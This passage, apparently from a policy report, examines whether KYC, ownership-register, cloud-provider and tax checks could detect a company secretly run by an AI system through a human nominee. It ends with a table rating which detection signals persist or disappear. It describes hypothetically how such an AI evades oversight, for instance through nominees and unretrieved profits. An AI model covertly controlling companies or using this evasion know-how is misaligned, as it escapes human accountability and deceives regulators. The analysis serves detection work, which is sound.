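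The proposal has never become a rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted. The proposal rested on two executive orders. The duties to report AI training and to make resellers check their customers came from Order 14110, which the president revoked in January 2025, according to a notice on GovInfo, the government's document site. The duty to verify foreign customers came from a 2021 order that depends on a national emergency, which the president extended in March 2026, according to a later GovInfo notice. The government could therefore still finish the part on verifying foreign customers, but it has had almost three years to do so.

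Industry groups opposed it. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, wrote with others that identifying customers would do little against hackers, and that the government should instead encourage programmes to deter abuse. Some earlier respondents had told the department that hackers were skilled enough to avoid identity checks. SIIA's members would have had to pay for the checks, but the objection is still good. It applies even more strongly to a company like Ana's, which would not need to avoid the check.

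Researchers have made a broader case for such rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that customers who buy a lot of computing should state what it is for. Providers would then look for use that doesn't match, such as a customer who claims to be running a model but appears to be training one. They would also share information so that a customer couldn't avoid attention by switching providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that authorities need to connect cloud accounts to particular people and companies to establish who is liable for harm. It warns that somebody might split a training run among several providers, and that AI-generated documents could make identity checks harder. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have providers log all use under a verified identity and refuse large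 amounts of computing to anyone unverified.

These proposals apply to training the most advanced models, which takes enormous amounts of computing. *Governing Through the Cloud* sees an advantage in how few customers can do this, because providers can check a few large corporations thoroughly. A company controlled by an AI system only needs to run a model, so it would be one of the many small customers these proposals don't cover.

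The United States adopted a rule on rented computing in November 2026, but it targets companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China and certain other countries. It restricts the supply of advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent those companies computing above a set threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The exporter should keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation. WilmerHale also doubts whether the Bureau of Industry and Security has the legal authority for the whole rule, because a bill that would have granted it hasn't become law.

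This rule goes further than a passport check. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that suppliers and data centres may need to know who their customers' customers are and how they use the computing. A similar duty could in principle reveal that one AI system was running many companies through a reseller, but this rule's threshold is far too high for that. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. If renting one chip costs $2.50 an hour, 750 would cost about $16 million a year, more than 300 times what one of Bottleneck Labs' agents would have spent.

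If the 2024 proposal became law without any threshold and Ana's company opened an account, the provider would only have to establish whether she was American. If she was foreign, it would also verify her passport and ask who owned or controlled the company, and she would truthfully name herself, as she did at the bank. The proposal might not cover a company that only subscribed to a hosted model, since it concerns infrastructure and some respondents wanted it to exclude software providers.

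FinCEN accepts that banks' identity checks don't establish ownership or control either, as National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* reports. Cloud providers' checks would be more useful later, once investigators suspected Ana's company. They could ask each provider whether it had an account in her name, and then request that account's login and payment records. Without such checks, they might not know which email address to ask about.

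### Profits that reach no human

The profits of a company controlled by an AI might never reach anyone, which would eventually look strange. Ana's company keeps €204,000 a year after paying her fee. If it saved all of that, it would have just over €1 million after five years, while its only shareholder still lived on €36,000 a year.

The bank can see that no dividends leave the account. Company accounts, which many countries publish, show the profits piling up. The tax authority can best see the whole pattern because it receives both the company's tax return and Ana's. Ownership registers don't collect this information, although Knobel's proposal to count anyone who benefits from a company as a beneficial owner would require some of it. Banks collect the payment data but have no duty to find out why an owner takes so little.

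Tax inspectors sometimes have their own reason to ask why a company keeps its profits. The United States has a special tax on companies that retain profits without a business need so that their shareholders can avoid income tax. An inspector who applied it to Ana's company would be looking for tax avoidance, but he would have to ask why she left the money in the company, and she might not know.

However, honest owners leave profits in their companies too. They may be saving for a warehouse, putting off a tax bill or planning to take their gain by selling the company. An AI-controlled company would look much the same in its first few years. An AI system that spent all the profits on expansion would build up no savings to explain, and one that paid Ana a normal dividend would make her look like any other owner.

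Investigators can identify a hidden human owner by tracing the company's money to that person. If no one collects the money, they learn only that the owner is behaving unusually. A human who planned to wait ten years before collecting would leave the same pattern as an AI system that never planned to collect.

### Similarities between separate companies

A person who controls many companies often reuses an address, a telephone number or a director. An AI system that ran 20 companies might also reuse wording in their contracts, buy from the same suppliers and change all their prices within the same few minutes. These similarities would remain even if each company had a different owner with a real passport.

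No ownership or KYC rule brings together the records held by registers, banks, suppliers and AI developers. Registers hold names and addresses but not contracts or suppliers. A bank can compare payments only among its own customers. A supplier sees its own orders, and a developer sees which accounts use its models.

Similar wording in two companies' letters may only show that they use the same AI model, since one popular system could write letters for thousands of unconnected businesses. Arbel and colleagues note that a "single" AI agent is often a group of running copies based on several different models, so companies under the same controller might not write alike. Companies that act at nearly the same time may also be unconnected, because ordinary pricing software reacts to a competitor's price cut within minutes.

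Comparing every pair of companies in a large register could produce mostly false matches, even with a very accurate test. A country with n companies has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 3 million companies make about 4.5 trillion pairs. A test that wrongly flags one in a billion unconnected pairs would produce about 4,500 false matches. Twenty companies under one AI system make 190 true pairs, so even if the test found them all, only about 4 per cent of its matches would be right.

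A group of companies that all match each other is much better evidence than a matching pair, because random errors would be very unlikely to link 20 unconnected companies in this way. In practice, though, the errors wouldn't be random, since 20 companies that share an accountant may have the same templates, filing dates and recommended suppliers. Investigators could rule out many of these groups by checking who the accountant was.

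An exact match between records is stronger evidence of a link than any resemblance. OpenAI and Hugging Face each had records of part of what happened, and they connected them through credentials that appeared in both. Supposedly separate companies might similarly use one payment card for 20 cloud accounts, or log in to 20 accounts from the same address. The 2024 American proposal would require providers to keep this sort of data, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* recommends that they share some of it. Bookkeepers and web agencies also pay for many clients' accounts, but they are far fewer than the companies that write similar letters.

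Searching for links between companies would not find an AI system that controlled only one. But it can discourage an AI system from running many companies, which is probably the more dangerous case.

### Asking without notice

The most direct way to find out whether Ana runs her company is to question her about it without warning. Suppose a tax inspector asks why the company changed its timber supplier in March. An owner who made the decision can usually say what was wrong with the old supplier, who else she considered and what she worried about. Ana signed the contract because the AI system told her to, so she may know the price but not why the company switched.

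The lack of notice matters because the AI system could explain the decision well. If the inspector emailed his questions, the system would draft a convincing reply and Ana would sign it. A bank's usual questionnaire has the same weakness. In an unannounced face-to-face conversation, Ana has to rely on what she remembers.

This evidence appears only when somebody asks for it. Tax inspectors, auditors, police officers and bank staff all sometimes speak to directors, but the standard ownership forms don't ask how a company makes its decisions. FinCEN's proposal of 17 November 2026 would expressly allow American banks to ask extra questions in riskier cases, but the ones it names concern an owner's immigration status and right to work. The same proposal would let banks get ownership details from third parties if the customer certified them, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes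 To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). That would save time, but it might give banks fewer reasons to talk to Ana.

Many honest directors would also do badly on surprise questions. The owner of a small shop may leave every purchase to a trusted manager, and a nervous person may forget why she did something eight months ago. No published test seems to measure how well such questions separate nominees from real directors. Suppose that 80 per cent of nominees and 10 per cent of honest directors can't explain their companies' decisions. If investigators questioned the directors of 3 million companies, of which 100 were AI-controlled, they would flag 80 nominees and almost 300,000 honest people.

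The questions would be far more useful after some other evidence had narrowed the field. If one in ten of the companies under suspicion had a nominee, the share of directors failing the test who really were nominees would be

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47.

That would be enough to justify a closer look, although it wouldn't be enough to accuse anyone.

An inspector could improve these odds by asking Ana about proposals she had rejected as well as those she had approved, since a director who really makes the decisions has usually rejected something. He could also ask one of the company's freelancers the same questions separately and compare the answers with the company's messages. The questions might also lead Ana to volunteer that she takes orders, which would be more useful than any mistake she made about timber.

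Ana would fail the test whether an AI system or a hidden businessman gave the orders. The inspector would need the system's logs or its bills to tell them apart.

The AI system could try to prepare the director by explaining every decision to her in advance. This would make her more convincing, but it would also give her the information she needed to disagree. If she began to disagree, she would be taking back control of the company. She might also just memorise the explanations and keep signing off on the system's decisions.

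### The signals compared

The table covers the signals discussed above, including those from identity checks and account monitoring. "Persists" means that an AI controller would still leave the signal or trip the check, "weakens" means that the signal would be less reliable than it is for a hidden human, and "disappears" means that there would be no reason to expect it. Where the last column says "measurement", the rating is based on tests of AI agents. Nobody has measured any of these signals in a company known to be under an AI system's control.

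| Signal | What it detects in a human case | With an AI controller | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's entry in a register | A false or missing owner | Disappears | The nominee really owns the shares | Reasoning |
| Circular or missing ownership | An attempt to hide the owner | Weakens | An ordinary company would do as well | Reasoning |
| Identity check, no human helper | Invented and stolen identities | Persists | All models failed AISI's 2025 test | Measurement, on old models |
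| Identity check, willing nominee | Controllers who can't find a front | Disappears | A real person passes | Reasoning, supported by court cases |
| Many applications by one person | Customers who shop around | Persists | Passports are in limited supply | Reasoning |
| A nominee who talks | The person giving the orders | Weakens | She may not know it is an AI | Reasoning |
| Unexpected payments | Money laundering and fraud | Weakens | Honest trade looks normal | Reasoning |
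| Behaviour during a login session | Thieves and bots | Weakens | Agents stand out, but a nominee can pay by hand | Measurement for agents, reasoning for nominees |
| Night work, speed, regularity, software access | Automated use of an account | Weakens | Honest companies automate too | Reasoning |
| Registration of AI agents | The person liable for an agent | Weakens | It is often voluntary and may name a stand-in | Reasoning |
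| Investigation of another crime | The owner behind the proceeds | Weakens | A lawful company gives no reason to start | Reasoning |
| Source of starting money | A hidden backer | Weakens | An established company has already answered | Reasoning |
| Luxury spending, divorces, lawsuits | An owner enjoying or defending assets | Disappears | An AI has no home, spouse or legal claim | Reasoning |
| Leaked files | Owners named in private papers | Weakens | The file may name only the nominee | Reasoning |
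| Computing bills | An undeclared line of business | Persists | The system has to run somewhere | Reasoning |
| Logs of a hosted model | Misuse by the account holder | Persists | The decisions pass through the developer | Reasoning |
| Logs of a model on private machines | Little, unless police seize the machines | Disappears | No outside firm has a copy | Reasoning |
| Cloud customer checks | Renters who use false names | Disappears | The nominee's answers are true | Reasoning |
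| Where the profits go | The person who receives them | Weakens | There may be no recipient to find | Reasoning |
| Links across companies | One person behind many companies | Persists | Shared cards and logins remain, if it runs several | Reasoning |
| Questions without notice | A director who doesn't decide | Persists | She still can't give the reasons | Reasoning |
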